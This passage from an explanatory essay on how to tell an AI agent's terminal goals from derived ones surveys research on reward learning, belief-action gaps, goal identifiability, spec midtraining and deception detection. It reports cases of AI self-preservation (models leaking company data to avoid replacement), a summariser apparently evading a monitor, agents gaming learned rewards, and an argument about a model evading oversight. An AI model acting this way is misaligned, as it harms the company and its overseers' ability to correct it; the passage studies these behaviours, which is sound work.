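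Making the food unpleasant changes what the outcome is worth. Many of the corrections discussed so far instead concern whether the act brings about the outcome at all. Experimenters can test this kind of correction too, for example by supplying food just as often when the rat does not press the lever. A rat that represents the connection between pressing and food should stop, while a rat that merely responds to the sight of the lever should carry on. Drummond and Niv treat sensitivity to either change as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. The two changes correspond to Hume's two mistakes, about the object and about the means.

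Habits of this kind should fade if the agent keeps learning and keeps seeing the results. An artificial agent that stops learning when its developers release it could not lose a habit this way, and would be in the same position as the rats during the test for as long as it was in use. A language model falls between these two cases. Its internal settings stay fixed during a conversation, but its behaviour depends on the text in front of it, so a user's correction can change its next action at once if training has taught it to respond to corrections. Stored value is a more plausible explanation for continued behaviour where a model has practised one response on many similar tasks and has seldom seen a reason to depart from it.

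### How training can turn a means into an end

An assistant that valued rewriting reports as an end in itself would not stop after five bad results, because they would not be bad by its own standards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how a common training method could produce such an agent.

Developers often cannot write down a reward function that captures what people want, so they estimate one from people's choices. They show someone two short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and look for a reward function that would explain the answers. The usual method assumes that she adds up the reward within each clip. But people also think about where a clip leaves things. If one clip ends with the agent at the top of a ladder that leads to a key, she may prefer it because she expects the agent to get the key next. Marklund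 and colleagues therefore give the probability that she prefers the first clip as

P = σ[(Σ r + V) − (Σ r′ + V′)].

Here Σ r is the total reward within the first clip, V is the value of the state it ends in, r′ and V′ are the same quantities for the second clip, and σ converts the difference into a probability. The usual method leaves out V and V′, so it can fit her preference only by treating the top of the ladder as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

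The value a person places on something depends on what she expects it to lead to, so an agent that learns a reward function from her choices also absorbs her beliefs about means. Marklund and colleagues use the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables more, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them more will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream. Suppose Alice does eat them for her health, and then learns that these particular vegetables do nothing for it. She no longer has a reason to eat them. The assistant could learn the same fact and go on cooking them, because the reward it learned for vegetables came from Alice's belief about health and doesn't depend on its own.

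Treating a means as an end might seem fairly harmless, since an agent that likes the steps towards a goal will presumably take them. Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example that it can be disastrous:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step, and then reaches the intermediate state.
- In the intermediate state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the final state.
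- In the final state, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one in the final state. Its total reward is 100 − 1 = 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the highest rate any policy can achieve. Now suppose the learned reward, or proxy, is correct except that it assigns M/20 = 5 to the intermediate state.

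| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state forever and gets the worst possible true result. A much smaller mistake in the proxy would have the same effect, because the agent prefers to stay whenever the proxy reward there is more than about 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the proxy reward in the final state.

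The result is so sensitive because the intermediate state has a low reward but a very high value. That state is one step from the payoff, so its value is about 97 higher than the common state's. The final state's value is only about 99 higher than the common state's. A proxy made up of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value is therefore enough to keep the agent in the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, the agent will get stuck however small the share of value in the proxy, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

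This happens because the agent cannot return to the rewarding state often and can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a route to it. Some real tasks have both features. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from human feedback. It had to use a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ended the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An automated therapist that had learned to value the short exercises might repeat them indefinitely, because it would earn no more reward once the patient recovered.

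Evolution may have shaped people in a similar way. Biologists often say that people desire food or play as an end in itself because natural selection favoured desires that served reproduction. Someone who learns that a sweetener contains no energy still enjoys the taste.

The theorem about severe failure applies only to the three-state example and assumes an agent that maximises the learned reward perfectly. Marklund and colleagues also think their exact definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real systems. Developers can watch for an agent that lingers in an intermediate state, and some ways of rewarding progress, known as reward shaping, leave the agent's best policy unchanged. But the failure can occur without anyone holding a false belief. In the example, the person judges the value of every state correctly, and the agent may know exactly how the states connect.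 If so, telling the agent that the intermediate state is only a route to something better would not correct any of its beliefs.

### When the belief does not govern the action

An agent might also have the right belief and the right goal and still act against both. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, written out as text, and collect a key to open the locked door that blocked the way to the goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose to move left, right, up or down.

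The researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its internal activity. This gave them a probability for each possible state of the task. They estimated how much the model valued each state, g, from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is then

R = max_a E[g(state after a)] − E[g(state after the chosen move)],

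where E averages over the states that the probes consider possible. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move according to its own decoded beliefs and estimated values. To get the figures for "before reasoning", the researchers made the model answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
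| Expected gain from knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became vaguer. It seems to have helped the model use the information it had rather than giving it a sharper picture of the grid. The size of the gap between moves and beliefs is less certain. The estimated values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, while guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. If those estimates are poor, a move that was reasonable given the model's beliefs can look like a mistake, so part of the gap may be measurement error.

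More direct evidence does not rely on the estimated values. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. This is a small sample, and the separate question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it moved. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, and recorded 682 changes of preference. The model's answers to six questions about the grid became more or less accurate at the same point in only 14 of these changes. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers remained correct, so a new mistake about those six facts did not cause those switches.

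Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning changed its move much more often than editing its internal activity did. When the researchers added a sentence calling the model's second-choice move correct, the model switched to that move in every case where it had been less than 70 per cent confident in its original choice. It still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases where that confidence was 95 per cent or more. Pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a push of equal size in a random direction. When the researchers replaced the activity for up to 12 words or word fragments at the end of the reasoning with activity from another decision, the model made the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

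The failed edits did not test whether a belief about a wall or a door affects the model's choice of move, because the researchers aimed them at the choice itself, at a place where they could read how decided the model was. The edits may also have been too narrow. An earlier study of the same model, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), replaced internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal stood somewhere else. Replacing it in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers at once could. The information that guides an action may be spread too widely for a small edit to change the action.

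Arghal and colleagues also tested what the model does with a useless key. When a door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door from the grid the model saw. The instructions still explained how keys and doors work, but also told the model to take as few steps as possible. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were off a shortest route, but 75 per cent of those took it towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. An agent indifferent to the key might be expected to do so about half the time.

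Fetching the key is a derived goal that rests on the belief that a door is in the way, and here the model sometimes fetched the key when there was no door. This is only an analogue of persistence, because nobody corrected a belief partway through a run. The model saw a grid without a door from the start. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general association between keys and progress in games, which the instructions did not always override. That would resemble a habit learned from the training text. The model may also have misapplied the instruction to fetch the key before trying to open a door. In 83 per cent of runs it left the key where it was, as an agent should if it wants keys only to open doors.

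Behaviour can also appear to outlast a wrong belief simply because the agent still holds it. In a version of the task without keys or doors, Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the grid as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four moves and often more than one is good. Even so, the result is a reason to check what an agent believes before concluding that its beliefs don't affect its actions.

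### Keeping a goal on purpose

In all these cases, nobody intended the behaviour to outlast its reasons, but Anthropic wants one of Claude's goals to do so. Its constitution for Claude (2026) gives very high priority to what it calls broad safety, which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems during the current period of development. Anthropic wants this priority not to depend on reasoning from Claude's other values, or on Claude's uncertainty about its own judgement.

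Training is unreliable, so a model might have bad values or false beliefs without knowing it, and people cannot yet verify its motives or reasoning well. If its acceptance of oversight were a derived goal, as the machine's deference is in the off-switch game, a bad argument could remove it as easily as a good one. The model might produce that argument itself, as Mythos 5 seems to have done when it played down the risk of its attack.

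Suppose a model has convinced itself that it should evade oversight, and c is the probability that it is right. Evading oversight gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, so a fixed refusal does better on average whenever

(1 − c) × L > c × G.

If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as a right one is good, the refusal is better unless c is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A model that treated oversight as a derived goal would reach the same conclusion if it knew c. But its estimate of c comes from the same judgement that may be faulty, and a model with corrupted reasoning could easily put c at 99 per cent. Anthropic therefore settles the matter in advance instead of relying on the model's estimate at the time.

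In some cases the model will be right, and this priority will make it hold back when evading oversight would have been better for everyone. The constitution acknowledges and accepts this. It limits the downside somewhat by allowing Claude to disagree openly and to refuse to take part in things it considers wrong, as long as it does not use deception or sabotage. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will see the reasons for safety and share them. Claude would then have two motives for safety, like the copy-editor who loves rewriting, and would continue to behave safely if it lost either one.

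A more awkward problem arises if training produces a goal slightly different from the one Anthropic intended. Telling an agent the truth can correct a mistaken derived goal, but not a goal that does not depend on reasons. If a model learned to value the approval of whoever was giving it orders, evidence that those people had stolen the model would not necessarily change its conduct, just as facts about nutrition would not stop Alice's assistant from cooking vegetables. Its developers would have to retrain it. That should at least be easier with a priority on accepting correction than with most other goals, because a model that has learned the priority properly will not resist. A model that has learned the wrong lesson about who is entitled to correct it may still resist.

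## Why behaviour alone does not show which goals are terminal

A developer who wants to change what an AI system does can correct its beliefs or retrain it. Correcting a belief works only on a derived goal, so the developer needs to know which of the system's goals are derived. The developer often can't tell this by watching what the system does, because every choice comes from a belief and a desire together, and different pairs can lead to the same choice.

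Suppose two assistants receive the same requests. The first wants to grant requests for their own sake and assigns a value of 1 to granting each one. The second cares only about the user's welfare, which it values at 2. It believes that granting a request secures the user's welfare with probability 0.5 and that refusing never does, so it values granting at 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a request takes effort c, both assistants assign a net value of 1 − c to granting it. Both therefore grant every request that takes effort below 1 and refuse the rest, so an observer could not tell them apart even from a log of ten thousand such decisions.

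Both assistants then learn that granting a request has only a 0.1 probability of securing her welfare. The first assistant's figures stay the same, while the second now values granting at 0.2 − c.

| Effort | First assistant, before and after | Second assistant, before | Second assistant, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

At an effort of 0.4, only the first assistant still helps. At 0.1 both help, so an observer who tried only easy requests would see no difference between them, even after the correction.

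Giving the two assistants more options would also distinguish them, without correcting their beliefs. Suppose a tool could check each request and grant only those that will benefit the user. Ignoring effort, the tool is worth 0.5 per request to the first assistant, because it grants only half the requests. It is worth 1 to the second, which loses nothing when the tool skips requests that won't benefit the user.

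### How much is belief and how much is desire

Even an unlimited menu of choices leaves something open. Let s be a state of the world that the agent is unsure about, and f(s) what an act f brings about in that state. The value of the act is

V(f) = Σ_s P(s) × u(f(s), s).

The second s in u allows for state-dependent utility, which means that the same thing can be worth more in one state than in another, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state, let K = Σ_s P(s)k(s), and define

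P′(s) = P(s) × k(s)/K and u′(x, s) = u(x, s) × K/k(s).

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and in every state the k(s) and the K cancel when P′ multiplies u′. Every act therefore keeps exactly the value it had. Choices fix the product of probability and utility in each state, and an observer can divide that product between belief and desire in endless ways. Here are two descriptions of the second assistant before the correction:

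| | Probability that granting helps | Value of her welfare | Effort, if granting helps | Effort, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 2 | c | c |
| Second description | 0.1 | 10 | 5c | 0.56c |

Under both descriptions, granting a request is worth 1 − c. New evidence does not distinguish them either, provided the assistant updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose it sees a complaint that is nine times as likely if granting does not help. The probability that granting helps falls from 0.5 to 0.1 under the first description, and from 0.1 to about 0.012 under the second. Under both, the assistant now refuses any request with an effort above 0.2.

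The second description looks contrived because it makes the same effort nine times as unpleasant when the help works. Standard theories of choice exclude it by assuming that some prizes are worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) uses an example about currencies to show that the probabilities inferred from someone's choices depend on which prizes are assumed to be constant in value. With invented numbers, suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 in another, and someone bets as if the states were equally likely and a dollar were worth the same in both. An observer who instead assumes that a yen has constant value will conclude from the same bets that she gives the first state a probability of two thirds. The observer cannot tell from her bets alone which currency has constant value for her.

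Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed a remedy in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983). They added data on what the agent would prefer if the experimenter specified the probabilities of the states. Since the experimenter sets the probabilities, the remaining differences in choice must come from the agent's utilities.

The goal is still derived after the rescaling, because under both descriptions the assistant helps only because this may benefit the user. But the rescaling hides how much of the goal's strength comes from the belief, which can matter a great deal when the belief is corrected. Consider two models that gain 1 from finishing a task that may harm strangers. One gives the harm a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 40, and the other gives it a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8. Both value going ahead at 0.6. If both became certain of the harm, the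 first would value the act at −39 and stop, while the second would still value it at 0.2 and carry on. Anthropic had to choose between roughly these two explanations when it tried to decide whether Mythos 5 had been deluded or reckless.

### A step that earns reward and a step that is merely useful

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem. A robot in a hallway can leave by a side door, which is worth 6, or fetch a key from a storeroom and then leave by the main door, which is worth 10. Each move of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. To the first robot the key is only a means, and reaching the storeroom earns nothing. The second robot receives an additional reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

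F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to every state, here 5 in the storeroom and 0 everywhere else. The second robot therefore gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it reaches the storeroom, loses 5 when it leaves, and loses 0.5 for each move it waits there.

| Plan | Value to the first robot | Value to the second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Side door | 6 | 6 |
| Storeroom, then main door | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9 |
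| Stay in the storeroom forever | 0 | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |

Both robots fetch the key and leave by the main door. They would also agree if the numbers were different, because along any route the reward for arriving in a state cancels against the deduction for leaving it. The additional rewards therefore sum to −Φ(starting state), which the robot cannot affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), where they recommended such rewards, known as potential-based shaping, as a safe way to speed up learning. They also proved that any other kind of reward added for moving between states changes the best behaviour in some environment. For example, a reward of 4.5 for every move that ends in the storeroom, with no later deduction, would make staying there forever worth 45, so the robot would never leave. Marklund and colleagues' agent, which got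 stuck in its intermediate state, had this faulty kind of reward.

Correcting a belief doesn't distinguish these two robots. If both learn that the key does not fit the main door, a trip to the storeroom is worth 0 to both, and both take the side door. One could fairly object that the second robot never wanted the key for its own sake, since it later loses whatever reward the key brings, and that the two reward functions describe one goal in two ways. For most purposes that seems right. The two functions lead to different behaviour only if that reward is never taken back. Suppose the side door is worth 4 and the task ends as soon as the robot reaches the storeroom. If the trainer has not set the potential of this final state to zero, the storeroom is worth 4.5 to the second robot, so it goes there, while the first takes the side door.

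### When the agent may also be irrational

Unlike the agents discussed so far, real agents make planning mistakes, and a mistake in pursuit of one goal can look like success in pursuit of another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including the agent's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add no information.

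Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Suppose the assistant with the board report corrects the typing errors and leaves the rest alone. Each row below predicts all of its behaviour equally well.

| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about the assistant |
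|---|---|---|
| The user gets what she wants | Competent, with some mistakes | It corrects the errors as a means to her satisfaction |
| 0 for everything | Produces this policy whatever the reward | It wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever it in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | It wants each of its acts for its own sake |
| −1 for whatever it in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | It dislikes each of its acts and always does what it dislikes |
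| The user does not get what she wants | The competent planner, reversed | It wants to thwart her and always chooses the worst means |

The third row is the problem for identifying terminal goals. The assistant it describes has no derived goals and is perfectly rational, so assuming rationality does not rule it out. Its reward function covers every situation, including those where someone has just corrected the assistant, so the function also correctly predicts how the assistant will respond.

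Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring the simplest description, which is the natural way to rule out the silly ones, favours them. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner and reward function together determine the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The second, third and fourth rows can be written as the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. The fifth row is the sensible description with two signs changed, so it is about as simple as the first.

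The sensible description probably has to be longer, because it must also include which acts were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each offer was due to bias. Observers also disagree about how to judge behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people asked what a rational person would choose in a well-known decision puzzle gave different answers and sometimes changed their minds. This half of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture.

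If this argument is right, a machine that tried to serve people by watching them, without assuming anything about how rational they are, would have a problem. Whatever it did, some reward function would fit everything it had seen and make its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Critics have proposed other measures of simplicity. A program that runs through the whole policy to look up each reward may be short but slow, so perhaps running time should count as well. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the odd descriptions can still count as simpler, because a planner can detect such a reward function and run the policy directly. Limiting the length of only one part does not help either, since each odd description has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long excludes the simplest cases, but one can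 then use the second row in some situations and the third in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single character. They reply that such a language would not be reasonable, though "reasonable" has no settled definition here.

A better reply combines simplicity with the assumption that the planner is competent. If the observer then looks for the simplest reward function, the odd rows lose their advantage, because wanting the user to be satisfied is much shorter to write down than a list of every act the assistant performs. But the observer now reads genuine mistakes as desires, so someone who fails an examination she could have passed appears to have wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something between perfect rationality and no assumption,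 and mention a method that starts by treating a person as nearly rational and then adapts to her systematic errors. People judge each other's motives and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take to show that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

One could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards could beat it, but Bob is betting as if he had that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, judge from his manner that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. To use invented numbers, winning might be worth 1 and losing −1 to the Alice who wants money, and the reverse to the Alice who wants Bob. If the first thinks she has a 0.9 chance of winning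 and the second thinks she has a 0.1 chance, calling has an expected value of 0.8 for both.

The two Alices make the same call, although their goals and beliefs are opposite. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is good, while the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is bad. Anyone who could read the procedure Alice runs would know which Alice was playing, provided that the part labelled "chance of winning" did represent that. Telling her what Bob holds would also help distinguish the two. An AI system's developers can do both more easily than Bob can, though it is hard to find out what a part of a neural network represents.

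### How much behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, work out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* what an observer can still conclude under generous assumptions. They assume that an AI system always chooses what it expects to be best, that the observer knows what it values, and that the system's beliefs about the results of each decision are correct in the environment where it trained, a condition they call "grounding". Only its beliefs about other environments are unknown.

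Their example is a system that chooses between an old and a new treatment, and whose goal is for patients to recover. In training, 40 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure. The new treatment cured all of these patients and the old one cured half. Each treatment cured a third of the other patients. The system therefore prefers the new treatment. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. Presumably it would still choose the new treatment.

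The system may not recommend the new treatment after the change, because it may believe that healthy blood pressure was only a sign of something else, such as general fitness, that made the new treatment work. Of every 100 patients, 40 would have had healthy blood pressure anyway. The drug changes nothing for them, so the system must expect the new treatment to cure all 40 and the old one to cure 20. It could expect anything for the other 60, so its estimate may lie anywhere from 40 to 100 cures for the new treatment and from 20 to 80 for the old one. Bellot and colleagues call the new treatment's estimate minus the old one's the preference gap, and here it lies between −0.4 and 0.8 per patient. They construct two complete models of the world that agree on everything in training but lead to different recommendations after the change.

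The bounds become informative when the new situation was already common in training. If a proportion s of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, and the cure rates for those patients are the same as before, the new treatment cures at least s of all patients and the old one at most 0.5s + (1 − s). The gap is at least 1.5s − 1, which is positive when s exceeds two thirds. If 90 per cent of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, the gap would be at least 0.35, and an observer could be sure that the system would not choose the old treatment.

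Weaker assumptions widen the range:

| What the observer knows | Lowest possible gap (new minus old) | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| The system's goal, and that its beliefs about training are exactly right | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| The same, but its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Its beliefs are right, but it pursues a measure of health of its own, which is positive at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient really is healthy | −0.64 | 0.82 |
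| Its beliefs are right, but its own measure may have nothing to do with health | −1 | 1 |

The last row describes an observer who knows nothing about the goal. Even if this observer knows exactly how the system behaved in training, they cannot rule out any decision it might make after the change. An observer who knows the goal cannot rule out any either if the system is told that something about its patients has changed but not what. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, which is why some tests vary what a system believes.

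Bellot and colleagues also ask what a system's conduct reveals about how it views its own effects. An observer can put limits on how much harm the system believes it does, where harm means leaving people worse off than another decision would have. But conduct can't show whether the system believes a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group, because any conduct is consistent with believing that the difference is zero. This is mildly encouraging for a refusal like the ventilation assistant's, since an observer who already knows what the assistant cares about can learn something from its conduct about the harm it expects.

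### The same training, different goals

Training creates the same ambiguity. A developer shows a model examples of good behaviour and hopes that it will learn the goal behind them, but the examples usually fit several goals. In their cheese experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations about cheese. One copy then favoured affordable things and the other American things, depending on the documents each had been trained on beforehand. The model was Llama 3.1-8B, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The documents discussed a specification of what the model should value. Li and colleagues call training on these documents model spec midtraining, because it comes between the general training on text and the fine-tuning on examples.

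The difference between the copies held on average over four training runs with different random seeds. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not the cheese conversations, showed the intended values less strongly. So the conversations, which favoured neither value, strengthened whichever one the model had read about. Nobody could have predicted the result from the conversations alone, or detected it by testing the finished models only on cheese.

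Li and colleagues then tried a case with higher stakes. They wrote a specification for how a model should regard its own replacement, which explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on documents about the specification, then on short conversations. In the test, the models managed a company's email, found out that they might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking the company's data.

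| Share of tests with harmful behaviour (per cent) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68 | 54 |
| Practice conversations that included written reasoning, no documents | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then practice conversations | 5 | 7 |

The reasons the documents gave the models seem to have carried over to a situation unlike the practice conversations. But the documents' advantage shrank as practice increased. When Li and colleagues used 80,000 practice conversations, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful behaviour with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. At that point the test can no longer distinguish a model that accepts its replacement for the reasons it read from one that has learned to behave acceptably in such scenes.

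Giving reasons for rules also affected how models handled them. After training on a specification that gave rules without explanations, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful acts 20 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-32B did so 6 per cent of the time. Adding explanations cut these rates to 2 per cent and zero. A specification of the same length that instead added more detailed subrules cut them to 12 and 2 per cent.

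Baines and colleagues made this ambiguity cleaner in their trading-ship experiment. Under the charter, a crew deserves a job based on its skill, its specialty and how long it has waited, not its price. The researchers could therefore set the prices in each example so that the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. Models trained on thousands of these examples practised the same decisions, whatever they had read before. When the researchers changed the prices so that the charter no longer favoured the cheapest crew, the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, and the one that had read about the charter followed the charter almost as reliably.

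They also tested whether models that followed some of the charter's clauses would also follow the others. The examples demonstrated five of the seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. Models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter. On the other two, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in a model called GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. If these models had valued the charter as a whole, they should have followed those two clauses much more often, but a tester who checked only the other five would not have seen the problem.

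The kind of practice also matters. With another model, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous decisions. When the model answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter had made a difference of only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after worked examples. When it did reason, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter, used them to narrow down the crews, and chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

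OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found even less lasting influence from a different kind of document. Researchers there trained copies of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on stories and articles in which AI systems behaved either well or badly, about 230,000 for each copy, and then trained the copies at length in reasoning. On questions close to the stories, the copies still differed as expected. On tests where they acted as agents, they did not differ significantly from each other or from a copy trained on neither set. The documents described what AI systems did in invented scenes and why, but they did not teach the model a specification of its own values, so the finding does not contradict Li and colleagues. It does suggest that, after later training, a model's early training documents can be a poor guide to its goals.

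### Lying or mistaken

Some safety methods require knowledge of both a model's beliefs and its goals. A deception detector, for example, is meant to recognise when an AI system is trying to make someone believe something false to achieve an aim. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody has enough of these examples, because the labels depend on facts about beliefs and goals that are hard to establish and may not be settled for current language models.

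Suppose the ventilation assistant tells the building manager that the laboratory is occupied when it is empty. The assistant may believe someone is inside and want to inform the manager, or it may know the room is empty and want to keep the fans running for some other reason. It would say the same thing in both cases, but only the second is deception.

Researchers often make the problem worse by prompting models to deceive, which they do because language models are usually honest by default. Smith and colleagues point out that such a prompt can change what the model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be lying, or it may be honestly reporting a new belief that the prompt gave it. It may also be playing a character because the prompt seemed to ask for one, without wanting to mislead anybody.

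A model whose behaviour misleads someone may have no goal of misleading. Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably not acting on a view of what the owner believes.

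Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model from an earlier experiment, which learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to get past the monitor, in which case using critical language would be a derived goal that rests on a belief about what the monitor looks for. Or it could be a reflex that training happened to reward. Because the training was so narrow, they expect that it was a reflex, but they say that finding out would take a separate investigation.

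Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, without asking why it made them. They would then need to know the model's beliefs but not its goals. They could also take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues think is sound for current models but may not remain so. Or they could train a model to deceive on purpose, but a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding only to the name, without aiming to affect what Alice believes. It helps most directly to change the prompt in ways that should affect the model's beliefs and see whether its actions change accordingly, though this requires knowing how the prompt affects those beliefs.

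Smith and colleagues think that beliefs and intentions are especially hard to attribute in simple conversations. A single reply gives an observer very little evidence. An agent that works for hours and has to choose again after each obstacle gives the observer more chances to notice that it keeps pursuing the same end by different means. But the assistants at the start of this section made ten thousand choices without revealing which of their goals were terminal, so a longer record helps only if it contains situations in which the competing explanations predict different acts.

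## Tests that change the belief and watch the behaviour

A belief intervention changes something the system believes while leaving its goals alone. This lets a tester create a situation in which the competing explanations predict different acts, instead of waiting for one to arise. In practice, the tester may fail to change the belief, or may change something else along with it. Either error can make the tester mistake a derived goal for a terminal one, or the reverse.

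### Guaranteeing the outcome in advance

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for what an agent intends. Suppose some other act were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If that act would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intended their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

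Formally, let π be what the agent does, π̂ an alternative, and U its utility. The agent intended the outcome if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcome fixed as π would have made it].

Suppose three assistants rewrite the board report. Each gets 10 if its goal comes about and loses 3 for the effort of rewriting, so rewriting is worth 7. The table gives the value of leaving the report alone.

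| What the assistant wants | No guarantee | A human editor will rewrite the report if the assistant does not | The user will be satisfied whatever happens to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satisfied user | 0 | 10 | 10 |
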